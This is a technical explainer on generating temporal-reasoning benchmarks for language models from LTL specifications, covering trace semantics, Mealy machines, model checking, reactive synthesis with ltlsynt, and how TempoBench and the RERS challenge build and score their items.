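# Generating temporal reasoning benchmarks for language models from formal specifications

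## Linear temporal logic, automata and checkable answers

A temporal reasoning benchmark for language models is a set of questions about the order, timing or causes of events, with an answer key that a program uses to score the models' replies. For many benchmarks, people write the key by hand. Software can instead compute the key from a formal specification, which states in mathematical logic how a system must behave. The software builds a small machine that meets the specification, runs it, and computes the answers to questions about the run.

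Questions about time are quick to write, but their correct answers can be hard to guarantee. For *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 English narratives and labelled every pair of events in them, 101,880 in all, with one of the thirteen relations of Allen's interval algebra (before, meets, overlaps, during and so on). They then tested the labels for consistency and found 32 narratives in which no set of start and end times could make all the labels true. They kept these labels as the target, so a model lost marks for giving the logically required relation. The effect on the scores was small. In October 2026, excluding the 32 narratives raised the score of the best of the five models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from 0.270 to 0.290 on macro-F1, which weights rare and common relations equally. But a consistency test catches only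 contradictions, so it misses any wrong label that is consistent with the others.

Annotators agree more on narrower questions. *A Multi-Axis Annotation Scheme for Event Temporal Relations* (2018) reports a Cohen's kappa of .90 and .87 between two experts on its two questions about event order, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The experts had first excluded every event they could not both place on the main line of the story. So hand labelling can be reliable when some events are left out, but two people may still agree on a wrong answer.

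When the machine is fully known, a program can compute the answer instead. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a bot that handles proposed code changes. Each day it receives two signals: whether the tests pass and whether a reviewer approves. On day 1 both are positive and the change proceeds to review. On day 2 the tests fail, nobody approves, and the bot outputs "hold". The day-2 signals don't affect this output, because the bot has only one transition out of its review state, which it takes on any input, and the output is always "hold". Anyone who has worked in a software team would probably still blame the failed tests. To establish that the signals didn't matter, a program needs an exact question, such as "starting from review, does any other combination of the two signals change the output?" The program tries all four combinations, finds the same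 output each time, and answers no.

### Traces and formulas

The usual language for exact questions of this kind is linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences of moments. It goes back to *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977). Pnueli wanted to reason about programs such as operating systems, which run indefinitely and so have no final result to check, and reduced most of the properties one wants from them to two kinds. An invariance holds at every moment of every execution, such as mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes never use a shared resource at once. An eventuality links one event to a later one, as when every request to an operating system eventually gets a response. To express these properties, Pnueli borrowed two operators from philosophers' tense logic, F for "at some time from now on" and G for "always from now on". Present-day LTL also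 has "next" and "until", which are not in the 1977 paper.

LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are statements, such as "client 1 is requesting", that are either true or false at each step. A trace is a sequence t[0], t[1], t[2], … in which each t[i] is the set of atomic propositions true at step i. In standard LTL the sequence is infinite. Every atomic proposition p is a formula, and if φ and ψ are formulas, then so are ¬φ ("not φ"), φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ"), X φ ("next φ") and φ U ψ ("φ until ψ"). "And" (∧) and "if … then" (→) are abbreviations, as in ordinary logic.

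The meaning of a formula depends on the trace and on the step at which one evaluates it. With "t, i ⊨ φ" for "φ holds at step i of trace t", the clauses, which Finkbeiner and Klein (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, give in an equivalent form, are these:

- t, i ⊨ p exactly when p is in the set t[i].
- t, i ⊨ ¬φ exactly when φ does not hold at step i.
- t, i ⊨ φ ∨ ψ exactly when at least one of φ and ψ holds at step i.
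- t, i ⊨ X φ exactly when t, i+1 ⊨ φ.
- t, i ⊨ φ U ψ exactly when there is some step k ≥ i with t, k ⊨ ψ, and t, j ⊨ φ for every j with i ≤ j < k.

The other two operators can be defined using these. "Eventually φ", written F φ, abbreviates "true U φ", which means that φ holds at some step k ≥ i. "Always φ", written G φ, abbreviates ¬F¬φ, which means that φ holds at every step k ≥ i. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0.

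The clause for "until" differs from everyday English in ways that confuse people. ψ must eventually hold, so a trace on which φ holds forever and ψ never does violates φ U ψ. φ may also continue to hold after ψ becomes true. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested students and researchers on LTL and found misreadings of both points in both groups. When 11 students explained formulas aloud, 9 overlooked the requirement that ψ eventually hold. It is also easy to miss that φ need not hold at all if ψ holds at step 0. Greenman and colleagues themselves list G(Red) U (not Red) as a formula that no trace can satisfy, although by the clause above any trace on which the red light is off at step 0 satisfies it.

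### An arbiter on a repeating trace

An arbiter is a circuit that shares one resource, such as a communication bus, between several clients. With two clients it has two inputs, the requests r₁ and r₂, and two outputs, the grants g₁ and g₂. Finkbeiner and Klein specify it with three formulas:

- G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂): the two grants never coincide (mutual exclusion).
- G(r₁ → F g₁): every request from client 1 eventually receives a grant (response 1).
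- G(r₂ → F g₂): the same for client 2 (response 2).

A formula that starts with G concerns infinitely many steps, but a person can still check it by hand if the trace ends in a loop. In the two traces below, steps 2 and 3 repeat forever.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | r₁, r₂ | g₁ | r₁, g₂ | g₁ | r₁, g₂ | g₁ | … |
| Trace B | r₁, r₂ | g₁ | r₁ | g₁ | r₁ | g₁ | … |

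On trace A, X g₁ holds at step 0 because g₁ is true at step 1. ¬g₂ U g₁ also holds at step 0, because client 2 receives no grant before client 1's first grant at step 1. Mutual exclusion holds because none of steps 0 to 3 contains both grants, and every later step is a copy of step 2 or step 3. Response 1 only needs checking at steps with a request, because "if r₁ then …" is true wherever r₁ is false. Client 1 makes requests at steps 0 and 2 and receives grants at steps 1 and 3, after which the pattern repeats. Client 2 makes its only request at step 0 and receives a grant at step 2. Trace A therefore satisfies mutual exclusion and both response formulas.

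Trace B is the same except that g₂ is missing from the loop. Mutual exclusion and response 1 still hold, but response 2 fails. Because g₂ does not appear in steps 0 to 3, it never appears, so F g₂ is false at step 0, where r₂ is true.

### What a finite trace can settle

A trace printed in a prompt is finite, and unless it has a marked loop, some questions about it have no answer. Traces A and B, for example, have the same first two steps, but A satisfies response 2 and B violates it, so those steps alone don't determine whether the formula holds. Seeing more steps does not help in general. However long r₂ has gone unanswered, the trace can still be extended to satisfy the formula by adding a grant to client 2 and then only empty steps, so no finite trace can refute an "eventually".

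A finite trace can refute "never" but cannot confirm it. If g₁ and g₂ are both true at step 3, mutual exclusion has failed, whatever happens from step 4 on. A plain "eventually" works the other way round, since a finite trace can confirm it by containing the event but cannot refute it. The response formulas combine the two operators, with an F inside a G, so a finite trace can neither confirm nor refute them. An open request may still get its grant, and a client whose requests have all been granted may make another.

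One experiment in *Safety Synthesis Sans Specification* (2020) uses an arbiter for n clients with a deadline: it must grant each request within n−1 steps. For two clients, the formula is G(rᵢ → gᵢ ∨ X gᵢ), which requires a grant in the same step as the request or the next. Trace A satisfies the open-ended version for client 2 but violates this one. The first two steps are enough to show the violation, because r₂ is true at step 0 and g₂ is false at steps 0 and 1.

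Another option is to switch to LTL on finite traces, usually written LTLf, which keeps LTL's grammar but ends time at the last step. In the semantics given in *Multi-Property Synthesis* (2026), X φ requires that a next step exist, and φ U ψ requires that ψ arrive before the trace ends. Every formula then has a definite truth value on every finite trace, but some values change. On the two-step trace that A and B share, response 2 is undecided under the infinite reading and false under LTLf. At the last step, X g₁ and X ¬g₁ are both false, which cannot happen in standard LTL. A question writer who prints a finite trace and asks whether "every request is eventually granted" must therefore choose one reading and tell the model which, or risk marking a defensible answer wrong.

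### Mealy machines

A trace records what happened once. To know what would have happened on other inputs, as in the question about the code-review bot, one needs the machine behind it. The standard model is the Mealy machine, a finite-state machine whose output and next state depend on its current state and current input. Formally it consists of

- a finite set of states S with a start state s₀,
- a set Σ of possible inputs and a set Γ of possible outputs,
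- a transition function δ: S × Σ → S, and
- an output function λ: S × Σ → Γ.

For the two-client arbiter, each input is one of the four subsets of {r₁, r₂} and each output is a subset of {g₁, g₂}. Given inputs x₀, x₁, x₂, …, the machine produces output yₜ = λ(sₜ, xₜ) at step t and moves to state sₜ₊₁ = δ(sₜ, xₜ). Both functions are deterministic, so the start state and the inputs fix the entire run. The sequence of unions xₜ ∪ yₜ is a trace of the kind that LTL formulas describe.

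Finkbeiner and Klein describe a two-state arbiter that keeps granting a resource to one client until the other makes a request. Client 1 has the resource in state A, and client 2 has it in state B. The arbiter moves from A to B when client 2 makes a request and from B to A when client 1 does. Otherwise it stays in its current state. A transition's guard is the condition on the inputs under which the machine takes that transition.

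| State | Guard | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | not r₂ | g₁ | A |
| A | r₂ | g₁ | B |
| B | not r₁ | g₂ | B |
| B | r₁ | g₂ | A |

Suppose that both clients make a request at step 0, neither does at step 1, and only client 1 does at step 2. At step 0 the machine is in A. It outputs g₁ and moves to B because r₂ is true. At step 1 it outputs g₂ and stays in B because client 1 makes no request. At step 2 it outputs g₂ again and moves back to A because r₁ is true. The trace is {r₁, r₂, g₁}, {g₂}, {r₁, g₂}. It ends with an open request from client 1, and the trace alone doesn't show whether a grant will follow. But the machine is now in A, where it outputs g₁ whatever the input, so client 1 will receive a grant at the next step.

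The specification alone would not have been enough either. Finkbeiner and Klein show that the smallest machine satisfying the three arbiter formulas also has two states, but it switches the grant at every step regardless of the requests. Started with client 1 on the same three inputs, it outputs g₁, g₂, g₁, whereas the first machine output g₁, g₂, g₂. Both machines grant to client 2 at step 1, but only the first does so because of r₂ at step 0, without which it would have stayed in A. The question "Which request led to this grant?" has no correct answer unless we know which machine produced the trace, so a benchmark has to put the machine in the prompt.

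Reactive synthesis automatically builds such a machine from an LTL specification, if any machine can satisfy it. According to the documentation of Spot's synthesis tool *ltlsynt*, if some controller can satisfy a specification, then a controller with finite memory can too.

### One trace or every run

Checking a formula on a machine differs from checking it on one trace because a machine has a run for every infinite sequence of inputs. A machine M satisfies a formula φ, written M ⊨ φ, only if the trace of every run satisfies φ. Model checking is the task of deciding by algorithm whether M ⊨ φ. *Live Synthesis* (2021) expresses this relation as the set inclusion Traces(M) ⊆ Words(φ), where Words(φ) contains all the traces that satisfy φ.

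Both sets are usually infinite, so no program can go through them one by one. The method that Finkbeiner and Klein describe searches for a violation instead. The first step is to negate the formula. For the arbiter this gives

F(g₁ ∧ g₂) ∨ F(r₁ ∧ G ¬g₁) ∨ F(r₂ ∧ G ¬g₂),

which is true of a trace if the grants coincide at some point or some request never gets a grant. The checker translates the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state device that accepts an infinite trace if it can read the trace while passing through specially marked states infinitely often. Then it combines the automaton with the machine into one graph, whose nodes pair a state of the machine with a state of the automaton. A path from the start that visits marked states infinitely often corresponds to a run that violates the original formula, and the checker returns that run as a counterexample. If there is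 no such path, every run satisfies the formula. The graph is finite, so the search comes down to looking for a reachable loop through a marked state, and it always ends. Pnueli had already shown in 1977 that the truth of any formula of his logic on a finite-state system is decidable.

The arbiter with states A and B is small enough to check by reading the table. No row outputs both grants. If client 2 makes a request in state B, the machine grants it in the same step. In state A, the request sends the machine to B, which outputs g₂ in the next step. The same holds for client 1 with the states swapped. All three formulas are therefore true of every run.

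The formula F g₂, "client 2 eventually receives a grant", holds on the run above, where g₂ appears at step 1, but the machine does not satisfy it. If client 2 never makes a request, the machine stays in A and outputs g₁ forever, and a model checker would return this run as a counterexample. The machine does not satisfy ¬F g₂ either, because the earlier run violates it. Exactly one of φ and ¬φ holds on a single infinite trace, but a machine may satisfy neither, so a "no" to "does the machine satisfy φ?" does not imply that it satisfies ¬φ. A yes-or-no benchmark can include questions about traces or machines, and a language model that confuses the two will give wrong answers even if it interprets every operator correctly.

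### From specification to score

A benchmark of this type has six parts: specification, machine, trace, answer key, prompt and score. Holzer and colleagues begin with public specifications, including arbiters, from SYNTCOMP, the yearly competition of reactive synthesis tools. A synthesis tool turns each specification into a Mealy machine, and a second tool runs the machine to produce traces of 3 to 15 steps. A program then computes the answer key from the machine and the trace. In one task, the language model must simulate the run; in another, it must identify which inputs were necessary for an output. The prompt describes the machine and the trace in words. The model must end its reply with an answer in a fixed JSON format, and a program compares that answer with the key.

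If the formal tools work correctly, the machine satisfies the specification on every input, and the answer key follows from the machine, the trace and the exact definition of the question. The tools can't guarantee that the original formula, which a person wrote, expresses what that person meant. Greenman and colleagues asked 29 researchers with prior exposure to LTL to translate English sentences into formulas, and 28% of the answers were wrong. In the opposite direction, from formulas to English, 15% were wrong. Errors in writing the formula do limited harm to a reasoning test, because a mistaken specification still produces a definite machine with definite answers. Errors in putting the formal question into English matter more, because a loosely worded prompt may pose a different question from the one the program answered.

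The score also depends on whether the program can parse the model's reply, which no proof covers. Holzer and colleagues give zero to replies that their program cannot parse. Such a rule can greatly affect results. On the hand-labelled narratives of Sakhawat and colleagues, one extra symbol made a model lose an entire row of its answer table. When they processed the same replies with a less strict parser, the share of event pairs for which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had a usable answer rose from 60% to 84%.

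## From a temporal specification to a machine

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of automatically constructing a circuit from a requirement on how its outputs relate to its inputs. Büchi and Landweber later solved it for S1S, a logic more expressive than LTL. *Reactive Synthesis from Extended Bounded Response LTL Specifications* (Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues, 2020) notes that their algorithm has non-elementary complexity, meaning no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds its running time. In 1989 Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner took up the problem for LTL in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*. Benchmark builders who start from LTL specifications rely on tools for the LTL version.

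### Synthesis as a game

Reactive synthesis is usually described as a game between an environment, which sets the inputs, and a system, which sets the outputs. In each round the environment moves first and the system replies, knowing only the inputs so far. The game goes on forever and produces an infinite trace. The system wins if the trace satisfies the specification, and otherwise the environment wins.

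Let I be the set of input variables and O the set of output variables. A strategy for the system is a function g: (2^I)⁺ → 2^O, which assigns a choice of outputs to every non-empty finite sequence of inputs. It is a winning strategy for a formula φ if, for every infinite sequence of inputs x₀, x₁, x₂, …, the trace

x₀ ∪ g(x₀), x₁ ∪ g(x₀, x₁), x₂ ∪ g(x₀, x₁, x₂), …

satisfies φ. A specification is realizable if the system has a winning strategy. The synthesis problem is to compute one.

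Realizability is a stronger condition than satisfiability, which only requires that some trace satisfy the formula. Suppose that the two-client arbiter must grant every request in the same step:

G ¬(g₁ ∧ g₂) ∧ G(r₁ → g₁) ∧ G(r₂ → g₂).

A trace with no requests and no grants satisfies this formula. But the environment can win at step 0 by setting both r₁ and r₂ to true. The system must then either output both grants, which violates mutual exclusion, or leave a request without its grant. Allowing one extra step, with G(rᵢ → gᵢ ∨ X gᵢ) for each client, makes the specification realizable, because a machine that alternates the grants satisfies every request in time.

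Spot's documentation has an even shorter unrealizable specification, F a, where a is an input. The environment wins by never making a true. For some unrealizable specifications, though, no single input sequence defeats every system. An example is G(g₁ ↔ X r₁), which requires a grant to client 1 exactly when client 1 will make a request at the next step. For any fixed input sequence, some system outputs the right grants. The environment can still win by observing g₁ and setting r₁ to the opposite value at the next step. In the games that synthesis tools solve, one player always has a winning strategy, so if a specification is unrealizable, the environment has a strategy that defeats every system.

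### The arbiter in ltlsynt

Holzer and colleagues build their machines with *ltlsynt*, the synthesis tool that comes with the automata library Spot. *Dissecting ltlsynt* (Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues, 2023) describes its steps in detail. The original two-client arbiter, with mutual exclusion and the two open-ended response formulas, is small enough to work through by hand. The tool's intermediate automata may look different from the ones below, but they must accept the same traces.

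The tool first tries to split the specification into parts that share no outputs. This fails for the arbiter because mutual exclusion connects g₁ and g₂. The tool then translates the formula into an automaton that reads a trace step by step and accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. For the arbiter, the automaton only has to track which clients are waiting. A client starts waiting when it makes a request without getting a grant in the same step, and stops when it gets one. This gives four states: neither client is waiting, only client 1 is, only client 2 is, or both are. If both grants ever coincide, the automaton enters a dead state and rejects the trace. Otherwise, it accepts the trace if, for each client, there are infinitely many steps after which that client is not waiting, which rules out requests that are never granted.

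This automaton is deterministic, since its state depends only on the steps it has read. The standard translation of LTL does not guarantee this, because it produces a nondeterministic Büchi automaton, which can have several possible next states and accepts if at least one sequence of choices gives an accepting run. For F G ¬r₁ ("from some point on, client 1 makes no more requests"), such an automaton guesses when the last request has passed. Guessing doesn't work in a game, because the environment has not yet chosen the later inputs, so the tool has to determinize the automaton.

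Deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every LTL formula, so *ltlsynt* uses parity automata. Each transition carries a number, and the automaton accepts if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is odd. To convert the arbiter's automaton, one can add a pointer to one of the clients, starting with client 1. If that client is not waiting at the end of a step, the pointer moves to the other client. The transition that moves the pointer from client 2 back to client 1 carries 1, and all others carry 0. If 1 occurs infinitely often, neither client waits forever. Otherwise, the pointer eventually stays on a client that waits forever, or the automaton enters the dead state. Six of the eight combinations of waiting clients and pointer position can occur, so the parity automaton has seven states, including the dead one.

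The tool turns the automaton into a game by splitting each transition into two moves. The environment chooses one of the four combinations of requests, and the system then chooses the grants. These two choices determine the next state. The system wins if the resulting infinite path meets the parity condition.

The tool solves this parity game with a variant of Zielonka's recursive algorithm. In a parity game, the winning player can always win by following a rule that depends only on the current position. For the arbiter, one such rule is to grant the client that the pointer indicates. After the grant this client isn't waiting, so the pointer moves on. The number 1 then occurs at every second step, and the two grants never coincide. The system therefore wins against every sequence of requests, so the specification is realizable.

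Next the tool removes the moves that the rule doesn't use and joins each choice of inputs with its reply to form a Mealy machine. In the example, four states remain, one for each combination of where the pointer is (client 1 or client 2) and whether that client is waiting. The waiting status doesn't affect the current or later outputs, so the simplification step can merge the states in pairs. The resulting two-state machine alternates the grants regardless of the requests. Finkbeiner and Klein showed that this machine is as small as possible. Finding the smallest machine is NP-complete in general, and by default *ltlsynt* uses a faster method that doesn't always find it.

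Finally, the tool writes the machine to a file. Its default is the Hanoi Omega-Automata format (HOA), a text format for automata on infinite traces. The alternating arbiter looks like this:

```
HOA: v1
States: 2
Start: 0
AP: 4 "r1" "r2" "g1" "g2"
acc-name: all
Acceptance: 0 t
controllable-AP: 2 3
--BODY--
State: 0
[2&!3] 1
State: 1
[!2&3] 0
--END--
```

The propositions are numbered from 0, and the line "controllable-AP" marks numbers 2 and 3, the grants, as outputs. In state 0, the label [2&!3] stands for "g₁ and not g₂", and the 1 after it is the next state. The label omits the requests, so the transition applies to any input. For competitions, *ltlsynt* can instead write a circuit of AND gates, inverters and one-bit latches in the AIGER format. The alternating arbiter needs one latch, to record whose turn it is, and no AND gates.

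### The cost of synthesis

Cimatti and colleagues give the complexity of LTL synthesis as 2EXPTIME-complete, which means that algorithms can solve it in time at most doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and that no algorithm can do fundamentally better on all formulas. The doubly exponential function 2^(2ⁿ) is 256 for n = 3 and more than four billion for n = 5. In the approach above, the nondeterministic automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and determinization can make it exponentially larger again.

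Most formulas do not come near this bound, and the number of signals is a more consistent problem. Duret-Lutz and colleagues (2025), working on a variant of synthesis for finite traces, point out that the automaton is doubly exponential only in the worst case, whereas the set of possible letters, 2^(I∪O), is always exponential in the number of signals. The two-client arbiter has four signals and thus 16 letters. A ten-client arbiter would have 20 signals and more than a million letters.

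How far tools get in practice is documented in the competition report by Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2022), *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*. In 2021 the winning tool solved 90% of 942 LTL specifications, with a limit of one hour for each. The other 10% are not a random sample, however. For tools that build a deterministic automaton and then solve a game, as *ltlsynt* does, the report allows a comparison between solved and unsolved specifications:

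| | Solved by at least one such tool | Solved by none |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 842 | 100 |
| Median formula length (characters) | 786 | 3,282 |
| Median number of inputs | 4 | 10 |
| Median number of outputs | 3 | 6 |

Shorter time limits exclude more specifications. When Renkin and colleagues gave *ltlsynt* 120 seconds to build the game for each specification from the 2019 competition, its default method timed out on 238 and hit an error on another 13. A benchmark builder who keeps whatever the tool finishes will therefore end up with mostly short specifications with few signals. Scores on such a benchmark are not evidence of how models perform on larger controllers, even though the builder did not deliberately choose small items.

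Restricting the specification language is one way to reduce the computation required. For Generalized Reactivity(1), a fragment of LTL, solving a game with N states takes on the order of N³ symbolic steps. Cimatti and colleagues propose a different fragment, built around responses with deadlines, for which they avoid constructing an explicit automaton. Such restrictions allow larger systems but exclude some temporal patterns, so they also limit what a benchmark can test.

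### Specifications from SYNTCOMP

SYNTCOMP has run since 2014 and keeps a public library of specifications. Some come from participants' research, some come from the literature, and the organizers generate others automatically. The LTL part includes arbiters, hardware components, parts of games for programmable chips, and a version of tic-tac-toe that never ends. These specifications were written to test synthesis tools, not language models.

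The files use the Temporal Logic Synthesis Format (TLSF), which Jacobs, Klein and Schirmer (2016) describe in *A High-Level LTL Synthesis Format*. A TLSF file lists the inputs and outputs separately and can contain parameters, sets and functions, so one file can describe an arbiter for any number n of clients. Setting n to 2 or 3 gives a particular LTL formula. The converter *syfco* produces this formula, and *ltlsynt* can call *syfco* directly.

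The revised version of TempoBench uses seven specifications from three families. Holzer and colleagues report these sizes for the machines:

| Family | Versions | Size of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiters with a buffer and priorities | 2 and 3 clients | 7–17 states, 14–72 transitions |
| Chomp, a game in which players take turns to remove squares from a grid | 2×2 and 3×3 grids | up to 69 states and 707 transitions |
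| Load balancers, which distribute requests fairly among servers | 2, 3 and 4 servers | 8–30 states |

Holzer and colleagues also report averages of 11.5 states and 38.6 transitions. These cannot be simple averages over the seven machines, because one machine with 69 states and six with 7 would already average 15.9 states. The averages must give more weight to the smaller machines, although the test items are supposed to be balanced across the seven specifications.

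Generating a sample takes seconds on one processor core. Holzer and colleagues call the benchmark "infinitely scalable", and each machine can supply a great many traces, but the 1,500 test samples all come from three kinds of controller. The training data use the same machines with different traces, so the test does not show whether a model trained on them can handle an unfamiliar machine.

### The RERS challenge

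People who test verification software faced a similar problem before benchmark builders turned to language models. A hard test needs a program that is too complex for current tools to analyse, so the organizers can't use those tools to find the right answers. Howar, Jasper and colleagues (2021), in *The RERS challenge*, mention a competition that settled some answers by majority vote, which can penalize the one tool that gets a hard case right. The Rigorous Examination of Reactive Systems challenge (RERS), held yearly from 2012, instead established the answers while the system was still small, then made the system more complex.

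The organizers generate around 100 LTL properties by filling in common patterns at random. They synthesize a Mealy machine that satisfies about ten of these by construction, making some random choices along the way. They then use model checking to determine which of the remaining properties hold, which is feasible because the machine is small. Next, they enlarge the machine with transformations that preserve its behaviour, add unreachable states, and translate it into a program in Java or C. Further transformations scatter the logic across the code and can encode it in arithmetic or arrays. None of this changes which properties hold, so the answers computed for the small machine remain correct for the large program.

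Participants receive the program and the properties without the answers. Because the organizers generate new problems each year, nobody can tune a tool to known results. In an earlier competition, ZULU, tools had to learn randomly generated automata. Howar and colleagues saw participants adapt their algorithms to the structure of these automata, which often made the algorithms worse at learning models of real systems. TempoBench draws on a public library, so it doesn't have the protection of new systems every year.

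Even a large program can contain an error that shows up after two steps, so for the 2020 challenge the organizers developed a way to control how many steps it takes for an error to appear. They call a problem (m, n]-hard if no run violates the property within its first m steps, but some run does so within its first n. A run violates the property once no continuation could satisfy it. To construct such a problem, they combine the automaton for the system with one that excludes every violation in the first m steps, and check that some run still violates the property by step n. In their example, the simplified automaton has five states for m = 2 and 201 for m = 100, and the larger one takes 1.3 seconds to build.

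The other concern was guessing. In 2012 the penalty for a wrong answer was one point, so a participant who found no error could report that the property holds without risking much. From 2016 the penalty for n wrong answers was 2ⁿ points, which proved too harsh, and from 2018 it was n².

For language models, the most useful part of this approach is that synthesis comes before the transformations. Synthesis only has to handle about ten formulas, so the computation it needs doesn't limit the size of the final problem. The transformations must preserve behaviour, and an error in one of them could make the answers wrong.

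### One specification, many machines

A specification usually leaves some outputs open, and the tool has to choose them. Renkin and colleagues use the formula a ↔ F x, with input a and output x. If a is true at step 0, x must be true at some point; otherwise x must never be true. One controller copies the first value of a to x forever. The one that *ltlsynt* builds keeps x true until a is first false, and false from then on. Both satisfy the specification. If a is true, false and true at steps 0, 1 and 2, the first controller makes x true at all three steps and the second only at step 0. The correct answer to "Would x have been true at step 1 if a had been true there?" is "yes" for both machines, but the correct answer to "Did a being false at step 1 change x?" is "no" for the first and "yes" for the second.

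*ltlsynt* makes these choices to keep circuits small, not to suit reasoning tests, because SYNTCOMP ranks solutions partly by the number of gates. In the arbiter game, suppose that no client is waiting or making a request and the pointer is at client 1. Granting client 1, client 2 or nobody leads to the same next position, from which the system can still win. The simplification step can choose the grant to client 1 because it allows states to merge. If a user switches simplification off, the circuit encoder makes the choice instead. It favors false outputs because they usually need fewer gates, so the arbiter may grant nobody.

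Some other tools look for a machine with one state, then two, and so on, until they find one that satisfies the specification. Running the same specification with a different tool, version or setting may therefore change some of the answers in the key. To make a benchmark reproducible, its builders have to publish the machines. If they take a machine from *ltlsynt* before the circuit stage, they also have to check that each input leads to only one output, because the tool's intermediate machines can allow several.

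### Contradictory assumptions

Many specifications have the form "assumptions → guarantees". The assumptions restrict what the environment may do, and the guarantees state what the system must do in return. If the assumptions contradict each other, no trace satisfies them, so the implication is true of every trace. For example, someone might add the assumption G r₁ ("client 1 always makes a request") to the arbiter's specification, and later add F ¬r₁ ("client 1 eventually makes no request"). Any machine would then satisfy the specification, including one that never grants anything, and a synthesis tool would correctly report success.

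A simple test for this is to replace the guarantees with "false" and run the tool again. If "assumptions → false" is realizable, the system can win by making the assumptions fail, whatever the environment does. The test also catches assumptions that are consistent but that the system can always force the environment to violate.

Some traces violate even sensible assumptions, and the specification then guarantees nothing about the controller's behavior. Holzer and colleagues illustrate their method with a controller for a music app. Its specification assumes that the user never presses the pause button while leaving the app, but both signals are true in the first step of their example trace. The specification is therefore satisfied whatever the controller does from then on. This doesn't affect the answer key, but the specification no longer explains why the controller behaves as it does, and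 a reader who reasons from the app's intended purpose may reach a different answer.

### Bugs and independent checks

Synthesis tools are complicated and can have bugs. In a table of changes to *ltlsynt*, Jacobs and colleagues mark one early determinization method as "bugged", and a later version of the tool removed it.

A separate check can catch such errors. With the option "--verify", *ltlsynt* model checks the finished machine against the specification. SYNTCOMP also model checks its participants' machines. If a machine is too large to check, the organizers assume it is correct, which Jacobs and colleagues say has happened only a handful of times. The check doesn't require determinization or game solving, the most computationally demanding part of synthesis. An independent model checker gives better protection than "--verify", because a bug in the tool's translation of formulas could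 affect both the machine and the tool's own check.

Holzer and colleagues write that their method needs "no post-generation verification", because the machines come from verified structures. For machines with at most 69 states, a check would take little computation. A bug in the synthesis tool, like a mistake in the formula, does little harm if a program computes the answers by running the machine, as in TempoBench's simulation task. But if the question is whether every run satisfies a formula, and the benchmark takes "yes" as the answer because synthesis started from that formula, a bug in the tool puts a wrong answer in the key.

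## Sampling traces and testing forward simulation

A benchmark builder has to choose which inputs to run a machine on, and this choice determines which parts of the machine the questions cover. Holzer and colleagues use HOAX, a tool that executes automata stored in HOA files. *Execution and monitoring of HOA automata with HOAX* (Di Stefano, 2025) describes how it works. At each step, HOAX collects a truth value for every proposition, looks for a transition out of the current state whose label fits these values, and follows it to the next state. The values can come from a text file, a person typing them in, or a random generator whose bias the user sets, and each proposition can have its own source.

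HOAX reads values for outputs just as it does for inputs, so output values drawn at random may not fit any legal transition. In the file for the alternating arbiter, the only transition out of state 0 requires g₁ to be true and g₂ to be false. If HOAX draws both grants at random, they meet this condition one time in four, and otherwise the run gets stuck. The user can set a rule for these cases, such as picking an option at random. Holzer and colleagues say their walks choose a random legal transition at each step, so the outputs in the trace always agree with the machine. For every step, they record the current state, the true propositions, and the next state.

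### What random walks reach and miss

The first version of TempoBench prints six steps of a walk through an arbiter that has an input called "upd". The arbiter changes state at the three steps where "upd" is true and stays in the same state at the other three. If the whole arbiter behaves like this and "upd" is true with probability 1/2 at each step, about half of all steps are loops, which make easy questions because the next state is the same as the current one.

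Random walks also spend most of their time in states that are easy to reach and hard to leave. Another TempoBench arbiter has seven states, numbered 0 to 6, and 16 transitions. State 0 leads to states 1 to 4, all of which lead to 5 or 6, and these lead back to 3 or 4. After at most two steps, the machine therefore stays within states 3 to 6, a group that Di Stefano calls a trap set. In a 15-step trace, at least 13 steps use the eight transitions inside this set, and the other eight transitions can occur only in the first two steps. One eight-step walk that Holzer and colleagues print uses only six of the 16 transitions.

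Randomly sampled inputs rarely trigger a transition whose guard fixes many input values. If a guard fixes the values of five inputs and each input is a fair coin flip, the machine takes that transition on an average of one visit in 32. A trace that visits the state 15 times has only a 38% chance of including it. Reaching a branch behind two such guards in a row requires ten matching values, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. Sampling uniformly among transitions instead of input values makes these branches more common. If the state has only one other transition, the chance of taking the guarded one rises from one in 32 to one in two.

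Builders can also bias the inputs, for example by making "upd" true 90% of the time. Or they can compute the shortest input sequence that leads to each transition, feed it to HOAX from a file, and continue at random from there. This guarantees that every reachable transition appears in some trace. Balancing the test set by specification and trace length, as Holzer and colleagues do, doesn't ensure that it covers every transition.

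### From checking traces to SIM

Holzer and colleagues at Columbia University and Barnard College released TempoBench in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. In the first version's forward task, the model received an HOA file describing a machine, along with a trace, and had to determine whether the machine accepts the trace. The pipeline produces only correct runs, so the answer would always be yes. Holzer and colleagues instead scored the individual transitions that the model reported. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 400 traces, mainly to check that the models could read the format.

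The revision calls its forward task SIM and describes the machine in words. The prompt gives the number of states and transitions, the start state, and one line for each transition. In the printed example, a machine with the inputs try₀ and try₁ has these transitions out of its start state:

| From | Guard | Output | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not try₀, not try₁ | not g₀, not g₁ | 1 |
| 0 | not try₀, try₁ | not g₀, not g₁ | 2 |
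| 0 | try₀, not try₁ | not g₀, not g₁ | 3 |
| 0 | try₀, try₁ | not g₀, not g₁ | 4 |

The trace follows. In its first entry, try₀ is false and try₁ is true, so the second line applies and the machine moves to state 2. For each step, the model must report the input, the output and the next state.

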